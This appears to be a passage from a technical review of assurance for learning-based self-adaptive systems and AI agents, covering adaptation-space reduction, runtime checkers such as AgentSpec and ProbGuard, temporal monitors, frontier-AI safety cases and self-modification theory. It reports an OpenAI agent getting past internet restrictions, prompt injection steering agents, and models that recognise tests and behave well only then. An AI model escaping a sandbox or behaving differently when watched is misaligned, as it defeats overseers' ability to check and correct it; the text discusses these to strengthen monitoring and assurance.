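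| What the learner does | What a mistake can cause | What guarantee remains |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts which configurations deserve analysis | The system misses a good configuration | A verifier has approved the configuration in use |
| Updates the model that the verifier uses | The verifier approves a bad configuration | The approval holds if the learned model is accurate |
| Chooses the change directly | The system adopts a bad configuration | Only past performance, unless something else checks the choice |

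### Narrowing the adaptation space

Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces*, present DLASeR+, which puts a neural network in front of a statistical model checker. In each cycle, it works as follows:

1. For each configuration, the network receives the settings and the current conditions, such as interference and traffic.
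2. It predicts whether the configuration will meet each threshold. The adaptation logic discards those that it expects to miss one.
3. It predicts the quantity to be minimised, such as energy use, and ranks the remaining configurations.
4. The model checker analyses them in that order until one meets every threshold. If none does, the system uses a fallback.
5. The model checker also analyses a random 5% of the configurations, and the network trains on all the results.

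Weyns and colleagues tested this on two simulated versions of DeltaIoT, the campus sensor network. The adaptation logic had to keep packet loss below 10% and latency below 5% of the cycle time while using as little energy as possible.

| | 216 configurations | 4,096 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations the neural network discarded | 57% | 89% |
| Configurations not analysed to make the choice | 95.7% | 99.5% |
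| Time saved, after allowing for learning | 90.7% | 94.5% |
| Extra energy compared with analysing everything | 0.24% | 0.05% |

On the larger network, a cycle took about 37 seconds instead of roughly 11 minutes. Choosing a configuration needed only about 20 analyses and the random sample needed about 200 more, so most of the remaining work is keeping the learner up to date.

The loss of quality depends on the goal. When Weyns and colleagues set the system to minimise packet loss instead of energy use, median packet loss on the larger network rose from 6.33% to 6.95%, an increase of about a tenth.

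In *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning*, Quin, Weyns and Gheibi (2023) got similar savings from simpler learners. Their larger example is a health service with 13,500 configurations, which together take about two hours to analyse. Passing at most 100 of them to the model checker cut this to about a minute. The system still met its thresholds for failure rate and response time, but its average cost rose by 2.7 cents. With up to 1,000 configurations, the increase was 1.4 cents.

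The small energy penalties on DeltaIoT are weaker evidence for the learner than they appear. When Quin and colleagues sent a random selection of configurations to the model checker, the network still used only about 0.6% more energy than with full analysis, evidently because most configurations use similar amounts. The thresholds are a better test of the learner. The system missed them in 28 of 300 cycles with random selection, compared with 12 with the learner.

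### What a wrong prediction can do

If the learner wrongly predicts that a configuration will meet the thresholds, the model checker wastes a little time analysing it before rejecting it. If the learner wrongly discards the best configuration, the system uses a slightly worse one. Discarding every valid configuration is more serious, because the system then falls back or breaks a requirement it could have met.

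In one of Quin and colleagues' tests on DeltaIoT, when they passed at most 10 configurations to the model checker, the system missed its thresholds in 7 cycles in which full analysis would have met them. With a maximum of 25, there were no such cycles. There were also none with DLASeR, the earlier version of DLASeR+, which has no fixed maximum and continues down its ranking until a configuration passes.

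Continuing down the ranking doesn't help if the network has already discarded the only valid configuration. The random 5% would probably miss it too, and DLASeR+ analyses that sample only after making its choice. A cautious design would use any time left in the cycle to analyse the discarded configurations before falling back.

Protection against invalid configurations is only as good as the verifier. When the learner ranks configurations poorly, more statistical checks are needed, and the chance of an error grows with each one. Suppose the model checker wrongly passes one in 20 configurations that slightly exceed a limit, and the learner ranks ten such configurations above the first valid one. The chance that at least one of them passes is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

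### A bound on the loss of quality

Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making*, worked out how much quality a system can lose by narrowing the set of configurations it considers. In their analysis, a linear regression predicts the packet loss of every configuration, and the system discards those with a predicted loss above a cutoff. A statistical model checker then estimates the packet loss of the rest, and the system adopts the configuration with the lowest estimate.

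Let *r* be the regression's mean squared error on new data, so that a typical prediction is wrong by √*r*. If the cutoff keeps at least one configuration whose true packet loss is within √*r* of the lowest available, the best configuration kept is also within √*r* of the lowest. The model checker's error, *κ*, adds to this margin.

Nobody can measure *r* in advance, but learning theory limits how far it is likely to exceed *r*′, the error on the training data. This gives

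loss of quality ≤ √(*r*′ + *δ*) + *κ*

(The paper prints the bound in more than one form, and this is the one that follows from its derivation.) The allowance for new data is

*δ* = *U*²√*ν* + 2*Uκ*, where *ν* = [*d*(ln(2*m*/*d*) + 1) − ln(*η*/4)] / *m*

Here *U* is the highest possible packet loss, *m* is the number of training examples, and *d* is the number of inputs to the regression plus one. More examples make the bound tighter and more inputs make it looser. The bound holds with a probability of at least

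(1 − *η*)(1 − *α*)²(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

where *η* is the risk that engineers accept of *δ* being too small, *α* is the risk that the model checker is wrong by more than *κ*, *n* is the number of near-best configurations, and *p* is the minimum chance that any one of them survives the cutoff.

In an example from the paper, the cutoff is 10%, the lowest predicted packet loss is 7% and a typical prediction is wrong by 5 percentage points. Then *p* is (10 − 7)/(2 × 5) = 0.3. With 25 near-best configurations, the chance that at least one survives is over 99.9%. If the cutoff is 8%, *p* falls to 0.1 and the chance falls to about 93%.

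These figures treat the prediction errors as independent. In practice, a regression that predicts poorly for one noisy link may do so for every configuration that relies on that link, causing all of them to be discarded. The theory also assumes that the training examples are independent and come from the same conditions as the new data, but on a sensor network, all the examples from one cycle share the same interference and traffic.

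Even if we accept the assumptions, the bound can be very loose. Gheibi and colleagues tested it on a network with 4,096 configurations, using 85 inputs, 30 training cycles and a *κ* of 1 percentage point. If *U* is 100%, *η* is 0.05 and every result from those cycles counts as an independent example, *δ* is about 990 and the bound is more than 32 percentage points. The actual quality loss ranged from 0 to 10.4 points and averaged 2.1. With their *α* of 0.1, the confidence is at most 77%, compared with 90% for the model checker alone.

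The bound covers only how close the chosen configuration is to the best one. Gheibi and colleagues leave the effect of a classifier on threshold goals to future work.

### When the data shift

A learner trained under one set of conditions can fail badly under another. Gheibi and Weyns simulated this on a version of DeltaIoT with 1,296 configurations (*Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems*, 2022). A model checker estimated each configuration's packet loss and energy use, and a learned classifier sorted the results into classes that the stakeholders had ranked by preference.

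After 250 cycles, the simulated conditions changed, and most configurations no longer belonged to any known class. The system still had the estimates but had no ranking for the new results. Its average packet loss rose to 38.0%, whereas an ideal classifier would have kept it to 17.7%.

Gheibi and Weyns propose "lifelong self-adaptation", which adds a second layer above the adaptation logic. This layer examines the results of the last 10 cycles. If at least 20% of them fall outside every known class, the layer fits new classes to them and shows these classes to an operator. The operator can correct the boundaries and then ranks the new classes. The layer then updates the classifier.

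With the operator's feedback, average packet loss after the change was 18.0%, close to the ideal. Without it, packet loss stayed at 38.0% because the second layer can detect a new class but not how much people want it.

Gheibi and Weyns varied the order in which the classes appeared. The operator-supported version achieved significantly better overall results in three of the six orders, and every method did well in the other three. However, the operator was simulated and always ranked the classes according to fixed preferences, so the experiments don't show how well or how quickly a person would rank them.

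The second layer's assurance depends mainly on this operator and on experiments with one simulated network. The layer assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cluster and that no more than five appear at once. It also does nothing if a change affects fewer than 20% of the results, even if the configuration in use is among them. If somebody ranks a bad class too highly, the system may still choose it even if the model checker's estimates are accurate. Engineers can reduce the damage by keeping safety limits as fixed thresholds that the classifier cannot change.

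*Distilled Lifelong Self-Adaptation for Configurable Systems* (2025) presents DLiSA, a method that stores the configurations it measured under earlier workloads and uses them when planning for a new one. This can speed up the search, but as with any stored result, an old measurement is not evidence about new conditions.

### Learning the model that the verifier uses

When a learner updates the verifier's model, the verifier can no longer detect the learner's mistakes. Confidence intervals help when the learner estimates a simple failure rate, but neural networks don't provide them for their outputs by default.

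Calinescu and colleagues developed DeepDECS for systems that use neural networks to perceive their surroundings. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) explains that the method combines these networks, which people cannot interpret, with an ordinary probabilistic model. Engineers measure how often the network is wrong, put those error rates into the model, and use probabilistic model checking to synthesise a controller that meets the requirements despite the errors.

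For illustration, suppose a robot uses a neural network to decide whether a crossing is clear. One crossing in five is occupied. The network reports an occupied crossing as clear 5% of the time, and a clear one as occupied 10% of the time. If the robot enters after one "clear" report, the probability that the crossing is occupied is

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.014

If the limit is 0.02, the synthesis can choose a controller that looks once and then goes.

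In fog, the network might miss 15% of occupied crossings. The probability then rises to 0.04, twice the limit. The synthesis would have to choose a more cautious controller, such as one that waits for two "clear" reports. This reduces the probability to about 0.007 if the errors are independent. But as with the retried alarm calls, errors made in the same conditions are likely to coincide.

*Online Controller Synthesis* extends DeepDECS to networks that change during operation. Its method, SADeepDECS, quantifies the updated network's uncertainty and synthesises a new controller with the model checker PRISM. Adaptation therefore still includes an independent check, but that check uses measured error rates, which may differ from those in service.

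Remeasuring the error rates also takes time. To estimate a 5% miss rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, engineers need data from about 1,800 crossings known to be occupied. A robot that enters fog cannot collect this data before its next decision, so it needs error rates measured in fog beforehand or a fallback such as stopping.

### Letting the learner choose

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions. Quin and colleagues describe several systems in which such a program directly chooses a single configuration, for example when placing virtual machines on servers. They note that this needs no formal model of the system, which helps when a model is hard to build.

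Without a model, however, a verifier has nothing to analyse, so the evidence is the policy's past performance. A policy with a high average reward can still cause occasional serious violations. At DeltaIoT's rate of one decision every 9.5 minutes, the 3,000 failure-free trials needed to support a failure probability below 0.001 would take about 20 days. If the program keeps learning during that time, the early trials will have tested a different policy from the final one.

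Weyns and colleagues cite work by Cámara and colleagues that combines reinforcement learning with quantitative verification at runtime. By contrast, they describe another reinforcement-learning method, by Kim and colleagues, as aiming for effective decisions without considering guarantees.

When a model exists, there is little reason not to verify the learner's single proposal before adopting it. On the larger DeltaIoT network, analysing one configuration took about a sixth of a second. If the proposal fails, the system could request another or fall back. This check would restore most of the guarantee that a system has when learning only narrows the adaptation space. A shield provides similar protection for individual actions.

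The same question applies to language models. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) reviews the use of generative models in each step of the MAPE-K loop, and *POLARIS* (2025) examines whether reasoning by several AI agents is the next wave in engineering self-adaptive systems. A language model can propose a response to a situation that nobody listed in advance. But the bound by Gheibi and colleagues is for linear regression, so it doesn't apply to language models.

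A language model's average performance on a simulated workload would not alone justify letting it reconfigure a system unchecked. An evaluation should also report how often the model's plans would have broken a requirement, and whether a separate checker stopped them. The checker first has to confirm that the plan is possible, since a language model may refer to a component that doesn't exist.

The verifier's model and requirements also need to come from a source other than the component that plans the adaptation. Researchers have used generative AI to write the goal models that describe what a self-adaptive system should achieve. If a language model writes a limit of 0.005 as 0.05 in the requirements and then plans to that limit, a verifier that uses those requirements will accept the plan.

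## Applying runtime checks and assurance cases to AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or sending an email, and carries them out through software tools. After each action, the model reads the result and chooses the next. Recent work puts a separate checker between the model and its tools, much like the enforcer that holds back a trading system's orders.

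### Written rules for tool calls

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing rules for such a checker. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The trigger is the proposed transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. AgentSpec works as follows:

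1. It intercepts the proposed tool call before the tool runs.
2. It finds the rules with a matching trigger and evaluates their conditions, which are small functions that return true or false.
3. If all of a rule's conditions are true, it applies the response. It can stop the task, ask a person, carry out a predefined action, or tell the language model which rule it broke so that the model plans a different step.
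4. If no rule applies, the tool runs as usual.

Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and handwritten rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is "over 90%", which apparently leaves out two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the flaw that the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or about 91%. Of the 31 programs they missed, 22 were in one category, programs that can leak secrets indirectly.

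The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about 17% of the alarms were false. All the instructions in the experiment were written to be dangerous. The share of false alarms could be higher in ordinary programming, where most programs are harmless, but the experiment did not test this.

AgentSpec's rules stopped a household robot agent from carrying out any of the hazardous tasks in ten test categories. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. One rule prevents it from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet, so it can water a houseplant but cannot pour water on a laptop. With the rules, the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. AgentSpec also prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios, although the driving software, Baidu's Apollo,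 does not use a language model.

Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an agent to finish a task. This does not include the time a person takes to answer a question.

The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the results are good evidence that the language can express useful rules but weak evidence about hazards that nobody has described. In a better test of this, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from a tenth of the cases, and those rules caught 87% of the risky programs among the rest.

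For the household agent, the paper gives two conflicting figures for the share of risky tasks the rules stopped. One is 95.56%, which it also gives as the rules' precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The other is their recall, 70.96%. If the recall figure is right, the rules missed nearly three in ten risky tasks. One rule was also too strict, banning all pouring.

### Predicting unsafe behaviour

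A rule about a single action may respond too late when danger builds up gradually. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use a Markov chain to estimate the risk in advance. Suppose a household agent that has turned on the stove may be out of the kitchen for at most 10 minutes. ProbGuard then takes these steps:

1. **Choose the states.** Experts pick statements that matter for safety: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, the time limit has passed. Each possible combination of true and false is a state.
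2. **Learn the probabilities.** ProbGuard counts the moves between states in recorded runs. It adds one to the count of every move that is physically possible, so that a move it has not yet seen doesn't get a probability of zero.
3. **Calculate the risk.** PRISM computes, for each state, the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe one.
4. **Intervene.** If this probability is below a threshold, ProbGuard either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

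ProbGuard's developers tested this on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A higher threshold is stricter.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

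Under the strictest halting rule, the agent was safe mainly because it rarely completed a task. Warnings reduced the number of unsafe runs by about two-thirds and the number of completed tasks by one-fifth, but one run in seven was still unsafe. Once ProbGuard has stored its results for each state, a check takes less than 50 milliseconds.

ProbGuard's developers measured its lead time and false alarms only on Apollo, so the results are not evidence about language models. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on safe runs. The lead time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds and was under a second in three scenarios. The check itself takes about 0.1 seconds, so a warning 0.01 seconds ahead is useless.

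Stricter thresholds gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.7, which gave the longest warning, the rate was 100%, so an alarm could not help the operator tell unsafe runs from safe ones.

No independent evaluation of AgentSpec or ProbGuard appears to have been published. Wang, Poskitt and Sun worked on both systems, so ProbGuard's comparison with AgentSpec is not independent either. The ProbGuard paper reports that ProbGuard used about 12% fewer tokens (the units of text a language model processes) than AgentSpec, but does not compare how many unsafe actions each prevented.

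### Whether a Markov chain can describe an agent

ProbGuard's calculation assumes that the agent's next state depends only on its current one. This assumption can fail in the stove example. Suppose the agent leaves the kitchen once per task, and half of its trips last 2 minutes and half last 12. An agent still away after the second minute is certain to break the 10-minute limit. But the chain has only one state for "away, stove on, limit not yet passed". Half of the exits from this state lead back to the kitchen and half lead to a violation, so the calculated chance of staying safe is 50% throughout the trip. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore interrupt every trip, including the harmless ones, and a threshold of 0.3 would interrupt none, even in the ninth minute.

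Separate states for each minute would solve this. ProbGuard's driving version does something similar by adding a countdown to the chain, but more states require more data.

Other parts of an agent's history are harder to add. A language model's next action depends on everything in its prompt, including the conversation and the results of earlier actions. Two agents in the same ProbGuard state may have read different instructions. ProbGuard's warnings also change the prompt, so a chain learned from runs without warnings may not describe what the agent does after a warning. ProbGuard does not update the chain during operation, so the chain is vulnerable to model drift if the developer adds a tool or replaces the language model.

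Engineers could test the Markov assumption by grouping visits to each state by what happened before and comparing what happens next. The ProbGuard paper names this assumption as a primary threat to its results but does not report such a test.

ProbGuard also learned each chain from only 30 runs. By the paper's own calculation, household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 at 95% confidence. Even that margin may be too wide. In one of the paper's illustrations, ProbGuard intervenes because its estimate of 0.86 is below the threshold of 0.9, but with a margin of 0.1 the true probability could be on either side of the threshold. The guarantee also does not cover errors from badly chosen states.

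### Temporal rules and fallible judges

Harm can also come from a series of tool calls that each look ordinary. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an instruction planted in an email or web page can steer an agent into such a series. AgentSpec's conditions can check the agent's earlier actions, but someone has to program the tracking for each rule. The paper instead proposes writing rules in a temporal logic that can refer to data and checking them with MonPoly, an existing general-purpose monitor.

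For example, an agent that manages customer accounts might have to back up each customer's records before deleting them:

for every customer *c*, G (delete(*c*) → O backup(*c*))

Here O means "now or at some earlier step". A monitor can check this rule exactly from a complete log of tool calls, and a checker can block a deletion that would break it. The rule specifies the customer because otherwise it would allow a backup of one customer's records followed by the deletion of another's. The log shows only that the backup tool reported success, so the engineers still need evidence that the backup works.

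Now suppose the agent must never send a customer a misleading message:

G (send → ¬misleading)

The temporal part is just as simple, but no log entry records whether a message is misleading. A person or another model has to judge that, and the monitor's verdict is only as reliable as their judgement. Suppose one message in 1,000 is misleading, and the judge misses 5% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 messages, the judge would catch 95 of the 100 misleading ones and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine.

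Recent systems separate these two parts. *MENTOR* (2026) checks the order and arguments of tool calls with formal rules, and uses a language model to label facts that appear only in ordinary text. If it blocks a call, it tells the agent which call has to come first or how to correct the arguments. Language models also translate the requirements into formal rules, so if a requirement were mistranslated, the system would enforce the wrong rule exactly.

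*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes an agent that responds to computer incidents. A monitor allows or blocks the agent's destructive repairs, while separate functions validate approvals and classify content. The example consists of four runs with a small language model, and the paper does not present it as a statistical study of such agents.

Some useful requirements are hard to express in ordinary temporal logic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that "a drift alarm fires within *k* steps" is easy to express, but a limit on the false-alarm rate over a moving window is not, because calculating the rate requires arithmetic. Stream-based tools, like those used on drones, suit such limits better.

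AgentSpec and ProbGuard both measurably improved safety in their authors' tests. For temporal monitors, the most informative evidence would come from tasks that other researchers designed. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* examines whether two existing security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, contain enough information to evaluate temporal rules. It checks the rules offline, which can show what a monitor would detect but not how an agent would respond to being blocked.

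### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as nascent the debate about safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The context of an agent's safety case includes the tools the agent can use and the data it can read, so giving it a new tool can undermine the argument even if the language model stays the same. A dynamic safety case would connect such changes to the claims they affect, as ENTRUST does for a new configuration.

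OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies safety cases to training, before a model is deployed. It argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

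The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the technical guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning and not deployment:

- **Alignment.** Developers check training tasks and scoring so that they do not reward models for exploiting flaws, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
- **Containment.** They repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, to find and close gaps.
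- **Monitoring.** They keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and monitor them live, with alerts that can pause a run.

Several kinds of evidence could make a safety case out of date. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models. A safety case that relied on those restrictions would have needed new evidence before training resumed. OpenAI's guidelines call for investigating such incidents to find their root causes. They also call for records of where developers have used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or score other models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. These records would help reviewers find other safety cases that depend on the same faulty model.

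OpenAI has a more explicit rule for updating its safety and security reports on models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says OpenAI commits to reconsidering the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The revision requirement matters more for agents than the six-month review, because a developer can add tools much more often than twice a year.

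Under the September proposal, several senior leaders review each safety case, and any of them can veto the run. They include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend the veto to the board and technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He would also count attempted harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would give reviewers earlier warning, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model as well as the safeguard.

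### What OpenAI has put in place

OpenAI had already expanded its monitoring before it published the guidelines. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These look at the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

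This is more useful for investigating incidents than for preventing them. An agent that makes a tool call every 10 seconds could make 360 calls in an hour, so OpenAI also needs sandboxes and other controls that work immediately.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced a safety case process. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not show that any particular safety case is sound.

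Outside assessment is at an early stage. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research (unrelated to the Apollo driving software), METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments will complement its safety cases. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

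Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how any redactions limit its conclusions, which will help readers judge how much of the evidence it could check. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

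## Judging which guarantees survive when an AI system rewrites itself or keeps learning

Runtime monitors and safety cases for AI agents draw on work on software whose designers knew what could change. The underwater vehicle, for example, can only choose from a fixed set of 147 configurations. An AI system that keeps learning, edits its own code or trains a replacement may have no such set. Writing out what each guarantee assumes helps in judging whether it still applies to such a system.

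### The conditions behind the guarantees

Most of the methods described so far need several of these seven conditions:

- **Known changes.** Every change comes from a set that engineers described in advance, even if that set is infinite.
- **Checkable requirements.** Engineers can write each requirement precisely enough for a program or a test to check it.
- **Observable parameters.** The system can measure the quantities that its model leaves open.
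- **A separate checker.** The part that changes cannot alter the checker, or the records that the checker reads.
- **Time.** The check finishes before the system has to act.
- **A safe state.** The system has somewhere to retreat to when a check fails.
- **Indifference to checking.** The system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking it.

Engineers of ordinary self-adaptive software had little reason to state the condition that a system must behave the same in tests as in use, because a sensor cannot tell a test from a mission. A language model sometimes might, and under OpenAI's training guidelines developers should track whether models recognise tests. Suppose a system fails in 5% of real uses, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate in tests is 0.5%, and running more tests makes engineers more confident in the wrong figure. If it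 recognises every test, it can pass the 3,000 trials that would normally support a failure probability below 0.001.

How far an AI system departs from these conditions depends on what it changes. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) notes that language models already revise their own outputs, train on data they generated, and rewrite their own scaffolding, the code that surrounds a model and gives it tools. The table applies the conditions to four cases, and its entries are judgements, not experimental results.

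| Condition | Classifier retrained in service | Agent with changing memory and tools | Agent that edits its own code | System that trains its successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known changes | Partly: the structure is fixed, but the learned values are not | Partly: engineers can list tools, but not future memories | No, unless edits are confined to a few functions | No |
| Checkable requirements | Usually, as error rates | For the order of tool calls, but not for "misleading" | As for any agent, plus tests of the code | Only for the uses that somebody foresees |
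| Observable parameters | Only if the right answers arrive later | Tool calls are visible, but the effect of a memory is not | Edits are visible, but their effects may not be | Training records are visible, but what the model learned is mostly not |
| Separate checker | Yes, if retraining cannot touch the test data | Yes, if every tool call passes through it | Only if the agent cannot alter the checker's code or inputs | Only if the old system has no influence over the tests |
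| Time | Usually: the old version can stay in use | Enough for simple rules, but often not for human review | Usually, before the new version starts | Usually, before release |
| Safe state | The previous version | Stopping, though a sent email stays sent | The previous code | The old system, unless copies of the new one are already in use |
| Indifference to checking | Likely | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain, and the old system may pass on a fault |

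The retrained classifier is closest to ordinary self-adaptive software. Weyns and colleagues describe the uncertainty that learning introduces as a lack of knowledge for the software, because it learns from limited data, and also as randomness for the user, because a statistical process produced the result. Engineers can measure each new version's error rate, but they may not finish before the next version replaces it. If they need 1,800 labelled examples, as with the robot at the crossing, and collect 200 a day, assessing a version takes nine days, while the classifier is retrained every night.

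Engineers could test each new version immediately on a stored set of examples, but those examples reflect past conditions. It is often better to update more slowly, keeping the old version in service until the new one has passed its tests. This resembles the approval of planned changes to aircraft, and it works because updates to the classifier can be delayed.

### Proof before every rewrite

Can a system that may change anything about itself still carry a guarantee? Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also holds axioms, which are statements it takes as true, about its hardware, its initial code, its environment and a utility function *u*, which scores expected future success. It then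 works as follows:

1. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs about them.
2. For each rewrite, it looks for a proof that *u*(switch now) > *u*(keep the present program and go on searching).
3. When it finds such a proof, the machine checks that it can still switch at the moment the proof refers to. It then runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

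The right-hand side of the inequality already includes any better rewrite the machine might find by waiting. Schmidhuber therefore shows that making a proven rewrite is better than waiting for an alternative, if the axioms are consistent.

The machine does not have to calculate either utility exactly. Suppose one subroutine will take 500,000 of the machine's remaining million steps. A rewrite that doubles the subroutine's speed saves 250,000 steps, so it is clearly worthwhile if switching takes 1,000. However, the machine must ignore any useful rewrite that it cannot prove useful.

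The Gödel machine needs neither a known set of changes nor a separate checker, but it depends completely on its requirements and its model. If the utility function leaves out a safety requirement, the machine could prove that removing a safeguard is an improvement. If the axioms about the environment are false, the proof fails just as a stability proof would for an aircraft that has since lost part of a wing.

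### Why a system cannot vouch for its equal

Proof runs into a deeper problem when a system approves a successor that will do its own reasoning. Suppose a parent uses a formal theory *T*, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and acts only when *T* proves that an action is safe. Its successor will use *T* in the same way. To approve the successor with a general argument, the parent has to prove for every possible action that

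Prov(the action is safe) → the action is safe

where Prov(φ) means that *T* proves φ. In words, whatever *T* proves to be safe really is safe.

By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves Prov(φ) → φ, then *T* proves φ. The parent can therefore establish the implication only for actions that *T* already proves safe. For any other action, the implication is true because the successor will never find a proof to act on, but *T* cannot prove the implication. The parent would have to work out in advance what the successor will do and then prove each action safe.

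The reason is clearest when φ is the statement 0 = 1. The implication then means that *T* never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that *T* is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved this about itself would also prove 0 = 1.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the problem for self-modifying AI in 2013. It is usually called the Löbian obstacle, according to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*. The problem matters because people would build a successor to handle situations its predecessor has not worked out. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares state the aim as reasoning reliably about future versions, even ones far more intelligent than the system doing the reasoning.

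The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, because its optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which cannot be proved from those axioms. The machine can still approve a faster subroutine by proving that it gives the same results as the old one. It is much harder to approve a rewrite whose value depends on what a new proof searcher will decide later.

One partial solution is to make each successor's theory weaker. Let *T*₁ be *T* plus the statement that everything *T* proves is true, and build *T*₂ from *T*₁ and *T*₃ from *T*₂ in the same way. A system that uses *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, and so on down to *T*, but the chain ends after three successors. Engineers can also avoid having to prove that a successor's reasoning is sound by restricting its actions to a fixed envelope that they have verified separately, although its decisions within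 that envelope may still be poor.

A third approach replaces proof with probability, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent's properties "tile" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. They argue that if an agent chooses its entire policy in one calculation, and its environment responds only to outward behaviour, a policy that includes self-modification can do no better than an unmodified policy with the same behaviour. They find this result unsatisfying because no powerful agent could realistically settle every decision in a single calculation.

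For an agent that decides case by case, the paper has to add an assumption that the agent's separate choices fit together well. It calls this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and tries to replace it with more realistic ones. It presents all its results as mathematical sketches.

Even a complete result of this kind would not show whether the properties are good, since an agent with a harmful goal could equally have no motive to change it. The assumption about the environment can also conflict with oversight. If an overseer inspects an agent's code and penalises what it finds, two agents with identical behaviour can get different results, so the theorem no longer applies.

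### Testing in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A tool that runs tests, for example, might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on the language model inside. Their system therefore tries each change on a benchmark:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of coding agents, which at first holds only one. It favours high scores and agents with few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
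2. The parent examines the records of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent edits a copy of its code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and promising agents go on to attempt more.
5. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

The language model and the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stay fixed throughout. The changes affect the agent's tools and working methods, for example by letting it replace one passage of a file instead of overwriting the whole file.

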